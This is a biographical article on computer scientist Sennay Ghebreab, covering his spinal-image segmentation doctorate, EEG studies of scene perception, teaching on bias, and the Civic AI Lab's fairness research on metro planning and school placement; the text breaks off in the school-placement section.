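# Sennay Ghebreab: from medical imaging and brain research to the Civic AI Lab

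## Education and doctoral research in medical imaging, to 2005

Sennay Ghebreab is an Eritrean-Dutch computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam (UvA). In 2020 he founded the Civic AI Lab, which studies artificial intelligence (AI) and equal opportunity, and he has been professor of Socially Intelligent AI since 2023. He previously worked on medical scans and then on brain research. His career includes both technical work on machine learning and the public debate over its use.

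The UvA is larger than Amsterdam's other research university, the Vrije Universiteit (VU). Its Informatics Institute is the Faculty of Science's computer science institute. During Ghebreab's doctorate, Arnold Smeulders, a physicist by training with a doctorate in medicine, led the institute's Intelligent Sensory Information Systems (ISIS) group. The group worked on computer vision (extracting information from images by computer) and image databases, and cooperated extensively with Dutch industry, according to a biographical note in *Strings* (2003), a paper by Ghebreab and Smeulders from that doctorate.

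### Early life and studies

The UvA's register of doctorates lists Ethiopia as Ghebreab's country of birth, under the entry *S. Ghebreab, 1973*. His parents came from Eritrea, which was part of Ethiopia when he was born. The family fled to the Netherlands when he was six, according to a 2019 interview in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, and he grew up in Rotterdam.

Ghebreab recalled some three decades later, in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (UvA), that he first wanted to study medicine. Then his family got a computer, and at the last minute he chose a technical subject instead. He wanted a broad university because he was also interested in social questions. Erasmus University was very close to his home, and many of his friends were going to the VU, which was already known for its diverse student body. He preferred the UvA partly because it paid less attention to diversity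 in those years. He reasoned that if he could thrive there as an Eritrean Dutch student, he could do so elsewhere too.

Ghebreab completed a master's degree in Information Systems in 1996. Marcel Worring, now a colleague at the Informatics Institute, supervised his thesis. In his inaugural lecture, *Infinity, Kaleidoscopy and Society* (2023), Ghebreab recalled that Worring had described both him and his work as kaleidoscopic at the defence. In 1996 he did graduation work with the Image Processing and Analysis Group at Yale University. A TU Delft biography gives its title as "A Visual Editor for Automated Feature Computation in Medical Image Database Management Systems". A feature here is a measurable property of an image, such as the curvature of an outline, and features let a database find images by their content rather than their captions. He would use both features and content-based search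 in his doctorate.

Ghebreab started his doctoral research under Smeulders in 1996 and received his doctorate on 3 July 2002, according to both the university repository's record of his thesis, *Strings and necklaces* (2002), and the register of doctorates. PublicSpaces' *Sennay Ghebreab* dates the doctorate to 2001, probably because he finished the research some time before receiving the degree. Computable dates the research from 1996 through 2001. The Informatics Institute issued an early version of the work on strings as a technical report, *Strings* (2001), and the journal that published the work on necklaces received the manuscript in June 2001.

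### The problem: finding a vertebra in a scan

Segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to an object. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections that together form a three-dimensional image, and before a computer can measure the shape of a vertebra in it, a person or program has to find the bone's surface. Vertebrae are hard to segment because they have many protrusions, lie close to ribs, organs and one another, and have edges that are clear in some places and faint in others. A program that looks for a smooth outline with even contrast will therefore make mistakes.

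Ghebreab worked with deformable models, which are curves or surfaces that start near an object in an image and shift step by step to improve a score. In the classical version, the score is higher when the boundary is smooth and passes through sharp changes in brightness. The boundary stops moving when these two criteria balance, ideally on the edge of the object.

The classical score depends on rules that somebody wrote beforehand. Ghebreab wanted to learn the rules from scans that a medical expert had already outlined. Tim Cootes and colleagues had also taken this approach with active shape models, which represent an outline as a set of points and learn from examples how those points vary. Ghebreab objected that a boundary is continuous, and that breaking it into points loses information about how neighbouring places relate. His thesis develops two techniques, strings and necklaces, and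 its last chapter combines them into a model of the lower spine. That chapter appeared in a journal as Ghebreab and Smeulders (2004), *Combining Strings and Necklaces for Interactive Three-Dimensional Segmentation of Spinal Images*.

For the spine model, they had CT scans of 18 elderly people, made to examine the aorta. They used six of these scans, from people with minimal spinal deformities, and concentrated on the lower four lumbar vertebrae, L2 to L5.

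### Necklaces: the surface of one vertebra

A necklace is a model of a single vertebra's surface. To build one, a medical expert places 144 points on the vertebra in each training scan, and the computer runs a smooth surface through them. It then records six numbers at each of 400 places on that surface. Three describe shape: the two principal curvatures, which are the strongest and weakest bending of the surface, and a mean curvature corrected for size. The other three describe grey levels by measuring how closely the pattern of brightness around the place resembles a point, a line or a sheet. The computer calculates the average and standard deviation of each number over the training scans, so the necklace holds the usual appearance of a vertebra at each place and the amount by which individuals differ.

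The computer also finds landmarks in these averages. It marks a point landmark where the surface bends sharply in both principal directions, as at the tip of a bony spur, and a curve landmark where it bends sharply in only one, as on a ridge. The nearly flat remainder consists of sheet points. These labels determine how the computer searches a new scan. Sliding a flat patch sideways hardly changes the picture, so the computer searches for a sheet point in only one dimension, inwards and outwards. It searches for a curve landmark in two dimensions and for a point landmark in three. Ghebreab and his co-authors compared the different kinds of point to different kinds of bead on a necklace.

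To judge a position in a new scan, the computer compares the values there with the values from training:

misfit = weight × ((trained average − value in the new scan) ÷ trained standard deviation)²

The division makes a deviation count more where vertebrae naturally vary less. By changing the weights, the computer can deal with the landmarks in order of reliability. It fits the point landmarks first to get a rough position, then the curve landmarks to get an outline, then the sheet points, and finally adjusts them all again. When one point moves, the others move with it by an amount that shrinks exponentially with distance, so the surface keeps its general shape.

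In *Necklaces*, Ghebreab, Smeulders and Pfluger (2002) tested the technique on 20 CT images of lumbar vertebrae, using cross-validation, which keeps the test images out of the training set. They compared it with a reduced version that treated every point alike. The full version came closer to the expert's outline in most cases, and over ten runs it needed on average 4,104 misfit calculations, compared with 9,055 for the reduced version. But when the computer misplaced a point landmark, the error spread to the points around it, and the result could be worse than without landmarks.

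Even when the surface started exactly on the expert's outline, it ended almost four voxels away (a voxel is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel). Much of this distance may be due to imprecision in the outline itself, since repeated markings of the same vertebra differed by 4.4 to 6.7 voxels, depending on the type of point. The accuracy experiments were also easier than real use, because each run began with the correct outline of the vertebra, which the researchers had shifted, turned or resized by a known amount. Nobody has that outline in practice, so the accuracy on a new patient could well be lower.

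### Strings: the curves of the spine

A string describes how features change along a curve. *Strings* introduced the technique on two-dimensional images, using 145 X-rays of neck vertebrae from an American health survey. Ghebreab and Smeulders measured three features continuously along each outline, including its curvature and how well its direction agreed with the edge in brightness. These features and their derivatives gave nine functions per vertebra. They applied functional principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding the few patterns in which whole curves vary together. Four patterns accounted for 83.9% of the variation. The technique is named for the plots of these patterns, which resemble diagrams of a string vibrating between two fixed ends.

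In a comparison with active shape models, strings gave better results when the starting position was close to the true outline. From further away, the two did about equally well, though strings occasionally did worse. Strings also took longer, about 95 seconds per image against 15. In a handful of artificial images, strings coped better with an object that differed a lot from the average. This fits the design, because a string model penalises implausible shapes but can still produce them, whereas an active shape model can only produce shapes within the variation it has learned.

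In the spine model, each string passes through the same point landmark on successive vertebrae, and together the strings trace the curvature of the lower back. Ghebreab and Smeulders recorded the three-dimensional curvature and the strength of the brightness edge along each string. The string technique can capture detailed patterns of variation, but they simplified the spine model considerably by using only the average and standard deviation along each curve.

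### Fitting the spine model to a new scan

The complete model has one necklace per vertebra, with strings connecting them. Its score combines the two parts:

total misfit = *a* × necklace misfit + *b* × string misfit, where *a* + *b* = 1

By choosing *a* and *b*, the user decides whether the surfaces of the vertebrae or the curves of the spine get more weight. The computer fits one vertebra, fixes it, and passes the result along the strings as a first estimate for the next. Ghebreab and Smeulders compared this to a marionette, in which a pull at a few points moves the whole figure.

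They demonstrated the method on a scan kept out of the training data. They first tried it on vertebra L4 alone. The user clicked on one spot to put the model roughly in place, then marked the approximate positions of the six point landmarks, which lie at the tips of the spurs that project from the back and sides of the vertebra. The computer then moved the point landmarks, after which the curve landmarks shifted towards the true boundary, particularly at the lower part of the vertebral body, and the sheet points found its upper and lower faces reasonably well. Most of the surface ended up in the right place, but some parts strayed, either because a neighbouring structure attracted them or because this vertebra differed too much from the average.

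The second trial took two neighbours, L3 and L4. Once the computer had fitted the first, the strings supplied a starting position for the other that needed no further clicks. Ghebreab and Smeulders judged that the segmentation succeeded "reasonably". They reported no error measurement and called the exercise an illustration of the concept. One scan and two vertebrae cannot establish how accurate the method is or whether it would help in a hospital, and they asked for a larger set of scans with more accurate expert outlines. They also expected trouble with scoliosis, a sideways curvature of the spine, because all their examples looked normal. Deformable models can also settle on a wrong edge if they start badly, which is the main reason the method relies on a user.

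Deep neural networks, which learn their own features from many annotated images, have since largely replaced such hand-built models, but *Learning Beyond Labels* (Parkkola, 2026) lists traditional image processing as still in use alongside deep learning.

### Image retrieval and the move to Rotterdam

The thesis is subtitled *on learning and browsing medical image segmentations*, and the browsing uses strings in a different way. Someone searching a collection of scans often has an object in mind that is hard to put into words. *Population-Based Incremental Interactive Concept Learning for Image Retrieval by Stochastic String Segmentations* (Ghebreab, Jaffe and Smeulders, 2004) proposed that the computer build up a "concept" of that object during the search. *Concept-Based Retrieval of Biomedical Images* shows the approach on X-rays of vertebrae from the same American survey. The user submits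 an example and gives feedback on the relevance of the images returned, and the computer refines the concept accordingly. The premise was that the concept depends on the searcher's preferences and subjectivity, so a fixed definition of the object would not work.

Ghebreab had left Amsterdam by the time these papers and the spine paper came out. From 2002 to 2005 he was a postdoctoral fellow in the Biomedical Imaging Group Rotterdam at Erasmus MC, the university hospital in the city where he grew up. The group belonged to the departments of Medical Informatics and Radiology, and he researched data analysis and information retrieval in biomedical databases there. He also co-organised the first international VISIM workshop, on searching large collections of medical images. In 2005 he returned to the UvA to connect computer vision with human vision, a subject he would study by recording the brain's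 electrical activity.

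## Brain research, teaching and the turn to social questions, 2005 to 2020

Back at the UvA, Ghebreab became an assistant professor in two research groups at different faculties, according to his TU Delft biography. They were ISIS, his old computer vision group, and the Cognitive Neuroscience Group in the psychology department, where Steven Scholte and Victor Lamme studied human vision. People can tell within a fraction of a second whether a photograph shows a street, a beach or an animal, well before they have inspected its parts. Researchers call this first impression the gist of a scene, and both groups wanted to know how the brain forms it so quickly.

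Ghebreab and his colleagues suspected that a crude summary of the edges in an image might be enough for a first impression.

### Contrast statistics

Contrast here means how sharply brightness changes at a point in an image, so it is high at edges. A computer can measure the horizontal and vertical change at every point, combine the two into one number, and count how often each strength of contrast occurs. The resulting histogram does not show where the edges are.

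Jan-Mark Geusebroek and Smeulders had found that these histograms tend to follow one family of curves, the Weibull distribution. Out of 45,000 stock photos, 60% followed it strictly, and the others either came close or were highly regular. Scholte, Ghebreab and colleagues (2009), in *Brain responses strongly correlate with Weibull image statistics when processing natural images*, wrote the curve as

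p(f) = c · exp(−((f − μ) / β)^γ)

Here *f* is a strength of contrast and p(f) is how common that strength is in the image. The constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to one. The origin of the curve, μ, is usually close to zero in natural images. To keep differences in lighting from affecting the result, the researchers removed μ, which left two numbers per image.

The first, β, is the width of the curve and is high when an image has many strong edges. The second, γ, is the curve's shape. When γ is around 1 or lower, most contrasts are close to zero and a few are very strong, as in a picture of one object against an empty background. As γ rises towards 2, the curve approaches a normal distribution, which is typical of cluttered scenes and textures such as grass. In one pair of photos, an eagle against a uniform background had β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, while a bird among tree branches had β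 = 5.0 and γ = 1.6.

### Whether the brain responds to these numbers

Neurons are unlikely to fit a curve to a histogram, so Scholte and colleagues first looked for a simpler way to estimate β and γ. Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex through a relay station, where cells called X-cells respond to contrast in a small spot and Y-cells pool contrast over a larger area. The researchers simulated both types with filters sized from published measurements in monkeys, then summed the filters' outputs over each of 1,599 photographs.

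The total for the X-cells had a correlation of 0.95 with β, where 1 would be a perfect match. The total for the Y-cells had a correlation of 0.70 with γ, and using both totals raised this to 0.82. So the brain could approximate the two numbers by adding up signals it already has. Filters of quite different sizes also gave good estimates of β, so the result does not show that the cells evolved for this purpose.

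To test whether the brain responds to β and γ, the researchers showed the photographs to 16 people while recording their EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. Each photograph appeared twice, for a tenth of a second each time. In some blocks the participants indicated whether it contained an animal, and in others whether it showed an indoor or outdoor scene. The researchers averaged the EEG responses to each photograph over all participants and compared these averages with the photographs' β and γ.

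The link was strongest at the back of the head, over the early visual cortex. There, 113 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, β alone explained 50% of the variation in the measured signal. γ alone peaked slightly later, at 23%, and adding it to β raised the total only to about 51%, partly because the two numbers tend to rise and fall together in natural images. Among other summaries of contrast, the median explained 31%, and two standard measures, Michelson and root-mean-square contrast, explained 7% or less.

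The study's best-known figure is that β and γ accounted for up to 71% of the EEG variation that Scholte and colleagues estimated any property of the images could explain. The images could explain only part of the total variation, because much of it comes from noise, differences between people or brain activity unrelated to the photograph. The influence of β and γ ended after about 200 milliseconds, although the brain's response continued for longer.

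All this is good evidence that the early visual cortex is sensitive to something β describes. It is much less certain that the brain uses β to recognise scenes, because β is closely related to other properties of an image. It had a correlation of 0.82 with the image's JPEG file size, a rough measure of visual complexity, so the brain could be responding to complexity without computing anything like a Weibull curve. Scholte and colleagues themselves called it "a distinct possibility" that the brain uses the two numbers.

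### Identifying a picture from brain activity

If β and γ explain so much of the response, it should also be possible to identify the picture from the EEG. Ghebreab, Smeulders and colleagues tried this with 32 people and 800 colour photographs. They presented their paper, *A Biologically Plausible Model for Rapid Natural Image Identification*, in December 2009 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

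They used a more elaborate measure of contrast this time. At each place in the image, the computer tried filters of several sizes and used the smallest one whose output rose clearly above the noise. It then calculated β and γ as before and learned, for each electrode, how the EEG depended on them:

predicted EEG at time *t* = β × w₁(*t*) + γ × w₂(*t*)

The weights w₁ and w₂ change from moment to moment, and the computer estimated them from 700 of the photographs. In his thesis, Ghebreab had treated the outline of a vertebra as a continuous curve, and here he treated the EEG signal over time the same way.

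The researchers used the other 100 photographs for testing. The computer predicted the EEG response to each photograph from its β and γ. It then compared the measured response to one photograph with all 100 predictions and picked the closest match. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with different random splits of the photographs.

Guessing would have been right 1% of the time. The best single electrode gave an accuracy of about 5%, and the 20 best combined gave almost 90%. Ghebreab and colleagues inferred that different parts of the early visual system process different types of images in different ways. When the computer made mistakes, it tended to confuse photographs with a similar overall layout, such as one of grazing cows and one of a loaded donkey. In a separate experiment with 16 other people and artificial images of scattered disks, accuracy was 94%.

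The response to each photograph was averaged over people, from 20 to 32 recordings. Averaging removes much of the noise, so these percentages do not show that the computer could tell what one person had seen from one glance. Ghebreab and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Kendrick Kay and colleagues, who used fMRI, a type of brain scan that tracks blood flow, to identify which pictures two people had seen. Kay's team identified 92% of the pictures for one person and 72% for the other with repeated viewings, but only 52% and 31% with single viewings. The EEG method would probably also do much worse on single viewings.

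The choice of electrodes may also have inflated the result. The researchers ranked the electrodes by how well each one identified images, and they do not mention using a separate set of photographs to do so.

### Later studies with Iris Groen

The two 2009 studies left open whether contrast statistics affect what people perceive. Ghebreab took up this question with Scholte, Lamme and the neuroscientist Iris Groen in *Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity* (Groen et al., 2012). They used 256 artificial images of disks in 16 categories, so that participants could not rely on the meaning of a scene. Images with similar β and γ produced similar EEG patterns, and the influence of the two numbers was visible in individual participants as well as in averages. In a separate test, people judged whether two images belonged to the same category, and they tended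 to confuse categories with similar β and γ. A computer could sort the images accurately using some other image statistics, but those statistics did not predict which categories people would confuse. This is better evidence than the 2009 correlations that the brain uses something like β and γ, though only for artificial images and a simple task.

The group then returned to real scenes with two closely related measures. Contrast energy measures the strength of the contrasts in a scene, and spatial coherence measures how fragmented the scene is. For *From image statistics to scene gist* (2013), participants rated how natural or man-made scenes looked, and spatial coherence in particular influenced their ratings. Both measures affected the EEG between 100 and 150 milliseconds, but the effect of spatial coherence lasted until about 250 milliseconds.

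*The time course of natural scene perception with reduced attention* (2016) reported two further experiments, on whether this early processing depends on attention. People either categorised scenes or did an unrelated task while the scenes were in view. Brain activity in the first 250 milliseconds was much the same in both cases. Attention affected later activity, and people who attended to the scenes remembered them better.

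The last study in the series examined how the brain processes a scene when a first impression is not enough. In *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection*, Groen, Jahfari and colleagues (2018) asked people to spot animals in scenes of low, medium or high complexity. When a complex scene contained an animal, the early visual cortex became more active from about 220 milliseconds, late enough to suggest feedback from other visual areas rather than input directly from the eye. Simpler scenes did not have this effect. Participants also did worse on complex scenes when they had to hurry. Groen and colleagues concluded that the brain needs little feedback for simple scenes and uses more for complex ones. On this account, contrast statistics may help the brain determine how much further processing a scene needs.

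### Teaching about bias in brains and machines

Ghebreab saw a connection between this research and prejudice. He told Computable in 2019 that the brain cannot use or store everything a person sees, so it relies on patterns from earlier experience. People quickly recognise a cow partly by the colours and textures of the grass around it, because cows usually stand in meadows. Computers learn similar shortcuts from examples that people have selected and labelled, and they pick up people's mistaken assumptions along with the useful ones.

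One evening in 2005, Ghebreab tried to leave a university building through a revolving door that had a camera with image recognition. The door turned for his white colleagues but not for him. He said the system had probably been trained only on pictures of white people.

In 2009 he taught a course called Information, Communication and Cognition. His students could hardly believe that machines could be biased, and were reluctant to accept that they themselves discriminated based on assumptions and labels. They changed their minds when he had them work with machine learning and showed them how a computer learns errors from data that people have misread or mislabelled.

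Over the next decade he taught pattern recognition and bias in the brain, in AI and in social networks. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam Faculty of Science's 2020 annual review, he recalled that students struggled at first to combine the disciplines but began to make the connections after a few years.

Ghebreab also became Head of Social Sciences at Amsterdam University College (AUC), which the UvA and the VU had founded in 2009 to offer a joint bachelor's programme in the liberal arts and sciences. According to AUC's job advertisement *Head of Studies, Social Science*, the head manages the team responsible for courses in subjects from anthropology, economics and law to health and cognition, at a college of about 900 students. Ghebreab held the post in September 2019, and the advertisement's deadline of 2 January 2020 fits with his departure that year.

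He also started giving AI lessons in primary schools around 2008, according to the University of Amsterdam's *5 questions for Sennay Ghebreab*. He taught the two oldest year groups, roughly ages 10 to 12, and later spoke to secondary school pupils too. He found that young people picked the subject up quickly. He wants the government to put AI in the national curriculum, and has compared learning to think in algorithms with learning to read, which people two hundred years ago did not consider necessary for everyone either. He also argues that early lessons would reach children from all parts of society, and that AI is unlikely to be fair unless people from all of them can contribute to it.

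### Putting teaching before research

In the annual review interview, Ghebreab said that around 2010 he decided to put his energy into the next generation instead of his own research. His publications suggest that he did not stop doing research entirely. Besides the papers with Groen, he co-authored work on estimating where people are looking, on recognising dyslexia from brain scans, and on how closely deep neural networks resemble human vision.

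The order of authors on his papers helps to explain this. On the University of Amsterdam's list of his publications, the last paper with Ghebreab as first author dates from 2011 and describes a method for finding groups of brain areas whose activity rises and falls together. Other people are listed first on the later papers, and Ghebreab is last on several, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. One of the most frequent first authors is Kandan Ramakrishnan, whose 2017 UvA thesis on aligning computer and human vision is also on the list. So Ghebreab seems to have stopped leading studies of his own but continued to work on those of younger researchers.

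He has also presented this as a matter of principle. In a profile on the Heriland website, taken from his own site, he says he avoids academia's "publish-or-perish" culture and supports ways of recognising researchers that reward cooperation over competition.

### From the lecture hall to public debate

After several years of teaching about bias, Ghebreab wanted to reach people outside the university. He found an opportunity in 2015, when Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas and many people wondered how a machine could discriminate. Ghebreab responded with a spoken column, "What computers can teach us about discrimination". He argued, much as he had in his lectures, that a computer that learns from people will also learn their prejudices, so people can learn something about themselves from its errors.

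He also worked with refugees, having been one himself. The City of Amsterdam first knew him as an Eritrean Dutch resident who helped newcomers integrate and participate. Officials did not learn that he worked at the UvA until he asked them to take part in the Civic AI Lab. He believes the city trusted him mainly for his connections with communities it found hard to reach, rather than for his academic position. He later joined an advisory committee on reception and integration at the Dutch Refugee Council, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Sennay Ghebreab appointed professor of Socially Intelligent AI* (2023).

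Alongside his UvA posts, he had a guest position at the VU and worked there for years on improving how newcomers take part in Dutch society. In 2019 Computable described him as a guest professor of diversity and inclusion at the VU, while the annual review lists him as a guest researcher at its Institute for Societal Resilience.

### Matching refugees to places

One of his interests at the VU was where asylum seekers should live. In the Netherlands, the immigration service and the agency that runs the reception centres decided this mainly according to who the person was and where there was room. Ghebreab thought an algorithm from Stanford University could do better. It looks for patterns in where earlier arrivals were placed and how well that worked out, then uses them to estimate where a new arrival has the best chance of finding work or getting an education. Ghebreab called it a very simple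 matchmaking system and said it was already proving effective in the United States and Switzerland.

The main published result is more tentative than that because it comes from a simulation. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Kirk Bansak and colleagues applied the algorithm to past records from those two countries and estimated that it would have raised refugees' employment by roughly 40 to 70% relative to the actual placements. Switzerland began a pilot with new arrivals that year.

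The method also has a weakness that Ghebreab's students would recognise. If employers in a region have discriminated against people from a particular country, the records will show that people from that country rarely found work there, and the algorithm may then send others from that country elsewhere. This could help individual refugees avoid those employers, but it would do nothing about the discrimination and could make it harder to notice.

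### Return to the Informatics Institute

Ghebreab saw the placement algorithm as an example of what AI could do for equality. In the annual review interview, he said he had spent about ten years mainly pointing out AI's dangers and now wanted to concentrate on its opportunities. In 2020 he returned to the Informatics Institute, where he became an associate professor and founded the Civic AI Lab.

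He also became programme director of the UvA's master's in Information Studies. He held the position by the time the faculty published its annual review for 2020 and still held it around 2024, when he said the programme was the same master's he had taken in the 1990s.

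## The Civic AI Lab: founding, funding and research

The Civic AI Lab studies how AI can worsen or reduce inequality in Amsterdam. The UvA and the VU run it with the City of Amsterdam and the Dutch Ministry of the Interior. The lab belongs to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network of research labs that universities run with companies or public bodies.

### Founding and funding

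Ghebreab hoped to start the lab at the end of 2019. ICAI requires a lab to have at least five PhD students, so that each lab is large enough to have an impact. Computable reported soon after the lab opened that one of the funders had withdrawn at the last moment, leaving Ghebreab without enough money for five. The City of Amsterdam, which by his account already trusted him as an engaged citizen, did take part.

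In July 2020 the University of Amsterdam announced the lab and its budget of €2.8 million. The city would give €400,000 over four years, the VU €900,000 and the UvA €1.5 million. The Ministry of the Interior was not yet a partner but later agreed to pay part of the costs. The lab opened on 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day.

By then Ghebreab put the total at €3 million, enough for five PhD students for four years. If that figure is exact, the ministry contributed about €200,000, but it may be rounded.

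The opening was online, with a lecture by Ruha Benjamin of Princeton University. Ghebreab, Haned and van Ossenbruggen (2020) signed the invitation as the lab's directors. That month the newspaper de Volkskrant ranked Ghebreab 195th among the 200 most influential people in the Netherlands and wrote that he was getting €3 million from the government to fight racism with AI. He found this description too simple and said he preferred the word "inclusion" because it sounds more positive. The description was also misleading about the money, since the two universities had promised €2.4 million of the original €2.8 million.

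### Aims and working method

Ghebreab wants the lab to develop AI that exposes unequal opportunities and AI that makes opportunities more equal. He thought that many developers focused too much on the technology's promise and too little on its effects on people. He pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and to a British algorithm that estimated exam results during the pandemic. The algorithm relied partly on location, which put pupils from poorer areas at a disadvantage.

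The partners together chose education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health as research topics on behalf of the city, and planned for five PhD students to work on them. In the health project, researchers would combine data on births and youth healthcare to find factors that predict later problems. For the environment, they would use street images to study differences between neighbourhoods in health, education, crime and income. For mobility, they would combine transport data with data on residents' social backgrounds to find out which groups have trouble getting around.

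The universities supply the researchers and most of the money, while the city contributes money and practical problems. Some city employees have done research with the lab. Maarten Sukel, for example, was the city's AI lead while he was a PhD candidate in the lab, according to *Civic AI Lab*, a unit in a TU Delft online course. The partners also wanted the lab to answer residents' and businesses' questions about AI. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, has published explanatory articles on subjects such as health inequality and "mobility poverty".

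### School funding and childhood obesity

Two of the early projects began with questions about why inequality persists. In one, on education, researchers set out to examine how the government distributes money among pupils and schools. Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam that inequality only seemed to be increasing, and that he wanted to know whether the money was going where it was needed. ICAI's *Civic AI Lab* describes the intended product as a model for predicting and distributing funding fairly.

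For the obesity project, PhD students worked with the Municipal Health Service. There was plenty of data, but it did not explain why obesity was more common in some neighbourhoods than others. The researchers planned to look at children's home situations, activity levels, and opportunities for sport and exercise. They hoped to predict trends in childhood obesity and help the city decide where to intervene.

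The lab does not appear to have published an outcome for either project. ICAI still listed both in 2026, but described only their aims. Much more information is available about the lab's work on public transport and school admissions.

### Planning a fairer metro line

A new metro line can carry many passengers and still do little for the poorer parts of a city. In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) studied how a computer could plan a line using different ideas of fairness. ICAI and the City of Amsterdam funded the work.

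The researchers divided a city into a grid of equal cells. A metro line is a chain of neighbouring cells with a station in each, and its length depends on a budget and a maximum number of stations. For every pair of cells, the computer has an estimate of how many trips people make between them. The benefit of a line is then

benefit = sum of the trips between all pairs of stations on the line

If the line connects to an existing one, the computer adds the trips passengers could make by changing trains. There are far too many possible lines to check them all.

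#### Three ideas of fairness

To see who benefits, the researchers sorted the cells into five groups by average house price, which they used as a rough measure of an area's wealth. They then gave the computer different goals, the simplest of which was to maximise the total benefit, no matter which group received it.

Another goal was to share the benefit equally. It would not work to minimise the differences between groups, because a line that served nobody would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore used the Generalized Gini Index, a weighted sum:

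score = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + w₅ × u₅

Here each *u* is the benefit to one group and each *w* is a weight. The index normally gives the worst-off group the largest weight, so a gain for that group raises the score most. In one version each weight was half the one before it, and in a stricter version a quarter. The largest weight made up about 52% of the total in the first version and 75% in the second. The paper's formula orders the groups from best to worst served, which would give the best-served group the largest weight. This is probably an error in the text, since the resulting lines did spread the benefit more evenly.

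The last goal came from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should give priority to its least advantaged members. Under this goal, the computer counts only the benefit to the fifth of cells with the lowest house prices.

#### How the computer learns

Michailidis and his co-authors used reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The best earlier method used a deep neural network that considered every cell in the city at each step. The researchers simplified the task with a program that picks a starting cell and then repeatedly chooses one of eight directions, under rules that prevent it from turning back or visiting a cell twice.

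The program keeps a table with a value for each direction from each cell. After it completes a line, it looks at how much benefit the line gained from each step onwards, and adjusts the values:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (benefit gained − old value)

At first it chooses at random, and later it mostly picks the direction with the highest value. It does this for 25,000 trial lines.

The table records only the line's current cell, although the value of going north from that cell also depends on where the line has already been. The researchers accepted this limitation because it keeps the problem small. For Amsterdam, 1,645 cells and eight directions give 13,160 values. A planner can look up any of them to see why the program chose a route, which would be much harder with a neural network.

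#### Data and results

The researchers tested the method on Xi'an in China and on Amsterdam. For Xi'an, they had a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones, and the task was to add a third line to two existing ones. They had no such data for Amsterdam, so they estimated trips with a general formula in which travel increases with the population density of the destination and decreases with distance.

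They compared their table method with deep learning and two older techniques, greedy search and a genetic algorithm. Greedy search starts with the busiest connection and repeatedly adds the piece that looks best at that moment. A genetic algorithm makes many candidate lines, then combines and alters the better ones. The scores below are averages over ten runs. Higher is better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

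| City and goal | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Deep learning | Table method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Xi'an, total benefit | 33.8 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 57.9 |
| Xi'an, equal sharing | 4.47 | 6.05 | 8.70 | 8.13 |
| Xi'an, equal sharing (strict) | 2.16 | 3.87 | 5.63 | 4.55 |
| Xi'an, poorest fifth | 6.73 | 11.07 | 16.41 | 14.65 |
| Amsterdam, total benefit | 6.17 | 26.1 | 35.7 | 29.9 |
| Amsterdam, equal sharing | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.37 | 2.53 |
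| Amsterdam, equal sharing (strict) | 0.38 | 1.35 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Amsterdam, poorest fifth | 3.83 | 8.80 | 11.57 | 9.75 |

Michailidis and colleagues were somewhat generous in concluding that their method performs about as well as deep learning. In Amsterdam, it scored 16% lower than deep learning on both total benefit and benefit to the poorest fifth, and both gaps were larger than the margins of error. It beat deep learning on equal sharing there, but so did the genetic algorithm, which scored highest.

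The method's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Deep learning needed 448,000 trial lines, about 18 times as many. The researchers also estimated that their method cut carbon emissions by a factor of 12 on average, from a little over 1 kg per training run to between 0.05 and 0.28 kg. These amounts are tiny, so it probably matters more that a city could run the program on an ordinary computer.

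The choice of goal changed who benefited. When the program maximised the total, the more expensive areas gained most, especially in Amsterdam, where they dominate the centre. Equal sharing gave a more balanced result but a lower total. When the program counted only the poorest fifth, the line in Xi'an also helped other groups, but the line in Amsterdam helped almost nobody else because the cheapest areas there lie close together in the southeast.

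The research does not propose an actual metro line. The Amsterdam trips are estimates, and house prices give little information about individual residents. Counting present trips, as the researchers did for Xi'an, may underestimate the needs of people who travel little because their transport is poor. The researchers warned that a badly chosen reward could favour already well-developed areas, and they wanted people to oversee any use of the method.

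#### Leaving the choice to planners

With this method, somebody has to choose a definition of fairness before the program starts. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) presents an alternative that gives planners several lines to choose from. Ghebreab was a co-author, as was Diederik Roijers, who works for both the City of Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The study appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026.

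Their program discards a line if another one is clearly fairer. For each line, it sorts the groups' benefits from smallest to largest and keeps a running total. If a line gives two groups benefits of 8 and 0, its running totals are 0 and 8. A line that gives them 5 and 3 has totals of 3 and 8, which are at least as high at every point, so the program drops the first line. Planners can relax this test with a single setting to see less equal options.

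The researchers tested the new method in Xi'an with two to ten groups. It did better than an existing method every time on a measure that combines total benefit with equality. With ten groups, the existing method left planners with more than 60 options, while two of the three versions of the new method left fewer than ten.

The "fairness guarantees" in the title are weaker than they sound. A line that gives one group 8 and another 0 is not ruled out by one that gives them 3 and 4, because the first line's total is higher. To address this, the researchers developed two versions that steer the program towards more balanced lines during training.

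### School places and strategic choices

The lab studies the system Amsterdam uses to assign pupils to secondary schools. Pupils can apply to any secondary school in the city and rank their choices. The city then puts the pupils in random order by lottery, and each in turn gets their highest choice that still has room. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, but a pupil with a bad lottery number can end up far down their list, in some cases at their 18th choice.

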